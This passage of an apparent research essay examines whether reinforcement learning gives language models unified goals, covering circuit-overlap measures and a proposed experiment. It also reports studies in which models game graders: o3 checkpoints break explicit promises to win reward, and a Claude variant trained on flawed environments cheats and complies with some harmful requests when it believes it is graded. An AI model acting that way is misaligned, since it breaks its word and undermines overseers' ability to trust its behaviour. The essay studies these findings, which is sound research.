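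The total number of components fell in this example, but that isn't a reliable sign of sharing either. If each circuit had instead shrunk to 20 components with no overlap, the total would have fallen even further, to 60. A better measure is the sum of the circuit sizes divided by the number of distinct components, which gives the average number of tasks that each component serves:

| | Components per task | Common to all three | Distinct components | Tasks per component |
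|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40 | 0 | 120 | 1 |
| Later, with sharing | 60 | 50 | 80 | 2.25 |
| Later, with smaller habits | 20 | 0 | 60 | 1 |

Chance overlap between large circuits is a particular problem for agents. The most faithful tool-calling circuit that Gong and colleagues tested included about 90% of the model's heads and MLP blocks. If the circuits for two tasks were both that large, their overlap would mean very little unless researchers counted edges or smaller components.

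The 50 shared components might also just keep sentences grammatical or format tool calls. Even addition and IOI share some components, so researchers need control tasks with the same format but a different aim. If 45 of the 50 components also appear in the control circuits, only five could be specific to the aim. The mechanism may include more than those five, since a goal could also work through general-purpose components.

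Even parts that do more than formatting may implement a skill rather than a goal. An agent might use the same arithmetic to save money in one task and to spend as much as possible in another. A model that cleanly separated goals from skills would use the same skill components for opposite goals, so the parts most relevant to whether it has a goal are those used across tasks with one goal but not in tasks with other goals.

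### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss two attempts to measure goal-directedness directly. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use behavior, calling a system goal-directed toward some outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimizing for that outcome. Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on the activations of models that had learned from either sparse or dense objectives, and took sparsity to correspond to goal-directedness. (A sparse objective rewards only a few outcomes, such as winning a game. This is unrelated to the sparsity of attribution graphs.) Such a classifier could succeed by detecting any side effect of the training objective, whether or not the model has a goal.

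Rajcic and Søgaard think both approaches fail. They object to the behavioral one mainly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse would run toward cheese in the same way whether it wanted that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Behavior also depends on ability. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. They note that a 2025 method from Everitt and colleagues partly solves this problem by first measuring what an agent can do, then comparing its behavior with the best it could achieve with those abilities.

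Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection to looking for goals inside a system is that the same goal can have many different implementations, even within one system. Circuit research supports the point about a single system, since GPT-2 small has at least two very different circuits that can perform indirect object identification (IOI). Rajcic and Søgaard also describe evidence from mice that the brain tracks an animal's progress through a task without having to represent a particular goal. If a language model had a similar progress tracker, it would appear in the circuits for many tasks with different aims, and researchers could easily mistake it for a unified goal.

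They also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. That conclusion seems too strong, because sorting two clouds of points is barely a goal, and very different weights can compute the same function. Xu and Rivera also used activations, which may be easier to compare than weights.

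Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, because any score reflects how well a researcher's description fits the system. But researchers can still ask the narrower question of whether one change inside a model redirects its behavior toward a different outcome in many settings, without settling what a goal is.

### Siding with the grader

Natural selection favors frogs that snap at flies. If the small black dots around a frog are nearly always flies, selection equally favors frogs that snap at black dots. Belrose and Pope discuss this puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and conclude that the frog has no precise inner goal. Developers of language models face a practical version of the puzzle, because a model that does what they intend and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended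 behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They then fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They put this information in training documents because a model might recognize it as a test if it appeared in a prompt.

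Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. At an early checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The researchers also tested beliefs about coding style, such as whether the grader prefers double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, late checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more than early ones, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to documents in general. In a separate test,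 training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat for reward raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results are better evidence of a unified aim than a falling circuit size would be, because beliefs about the grader affected both promises and coding style. But Højmark and colleagues didn't look for the components involved, so a single mechanism could use these beliefs in every task, or many separate heuristics could each respond to them. Their method also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal.

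Reward-seeking can depend on context. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* gives an example from Anthropic, where Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to cheat, and the cheating spread to other graded tasks. Without a grader, it was no worse than ordinary Claude at refusing harmful requests, but it complied with some of them when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. A mechanism behind this behavior might be shared across all graded tasks and have little effect elsewhere, so an experiment that used only graded tasks would make it look universal.

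The trend also doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find it.

### Why varied training might unify behavior

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

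Training in more environments may favor general strategies over local skills, because general strategies can get more practice. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes split evenly across 10 environments. A skill that works in only one environment gets 1,000 episodes of practice, while a strategy that works in all of them can get 10,000, or 10 times as many. With 1,000 environments, the local skill gets only 10 episodes, while the general strategy can still get 10,000, or 1,000 times as many.

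*Physics of RL*, a forum post with an earlier toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. Its model rarely reasons about reward at the start of training. The rarer this reasoning is at first, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the required variety against the initial frequency is close to a straight line.

This supports Carlsmith's expectation that variety favors more general reasoning, but it doesn't show that training has produced a goal. Arithmetic isn't a goal, but training would also strengthen it because it is useful in many environments.

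A trait can spread during training without being the reason for the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to how strongly it correlates with success. In one experiment, the researchers used GRPO to train a simple policy that chose from a fixed list of actions. They kept the reward function the same but varied how the trait related to good actions. The trait spread when it correlated positively with reward and declined when it correlated negatively. Components that become active in more and more tasks during reinforcement learning may likewise accompany successful behavior without producing it, so researchers still have to test what those components do.

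### A test that could tell the views apart

A decisive study would combine circuit counts with changes to the model's aim. For example, researchers could train one agent in six environments. It would earn more reward for choosing cheaper options in shopping, travel booking and server rental, and for choosing faster options in three control environments, which are meeting scheduling, parcel delivery and customer support. The prompts would never state either aim, so the agent would have to learn both from the rewards.

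Price must not coincide with something easier to notice, such as being first on the list. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, but moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes fixed this.

The study would then have five steps:

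1. **Match the decisions.** Save the agent's history just before a choice and give every checkpoint the same history. In the corrupted prompt, swap only the two options' prices, or their waiting times in the control environments.
2. **Match competence.** Compare checkpoints on choices that they get right equally often and with similar differences between clean and corrupted scores.
3. **Measure full curves.** Search for a new circuit in each environment at each checkpoint, plot its whole faithfulness curve, and repeat the search on resampled prompts.
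4. **Compare overlap.** Check whether the three low-cost circuits share more with one another than with the control circuits, and more than chance predicts. Also run each circuit on the other environments' prompts.
5. **Edit the aim.** Use shopping and travel to find an internal change that makes the agent prefer expensive options, then apply it to server rental.

The fifth step is the most important, and it needs its own controls. The edit might only make the agent misread prices, so researchers should check that the edited agent can still say which option is cheaper. The agent should also look for expensive options over many steps, including by methods it didn't use in the first two environments, while its choices in the control environments stay the same. An edit that changes only the agent's next click would be no more informative about goals than the tool-call vector.

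The results would favor different views:

| Result | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| Low-cost circuits increasingly share parts that controls don't, and one edit redirects all three environments without loss of skill | A fairly clean goal |
| One edit redirects all three environments, but the circuits share few parts | A common representation that different components write and read |
| The edit changes the aim everywhere but makes the agent less competent | A messy goal, with values and abilities mixed together |
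| Circuits shrink but stay separate, and each edit works in only one environment | Separate heuristics |
| Sharing rises equally between low-cost and control environments | General skills or formatting |

Circuit size appears in only one of these rows, and even there the separate edits provide most of the evidence. The first result would count against Belrose and Pope's claim that training is unlikely to produce a separate goal. It wouldn't refute their philosophical view, because they could still describe the goal as a summary of how the agent behaves. The fourth result would count against a clean goal in that agent, though researchers might also get it because they failed to find the right edit.

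Three environments per aim may be too few to rule out coincidence. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested agents from more than 100 sequences of training tasks in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Testing behavior at that scale is feasible, but finding a circuit in each environment at every checkpoint would take far more work.

None of the studies that tracked circuits through post-training used this design or tested whether one edit could redirect an agent across environments. Højmark and colleagues had suitable checkpoints and a clear conflict between aims, but measured only behavior. Outside researchers can examine the internals of the Olmo 3 checkpoints, but vigji found no increase in reward-seeking there, so they would probably have to train that aim into the model themselves.
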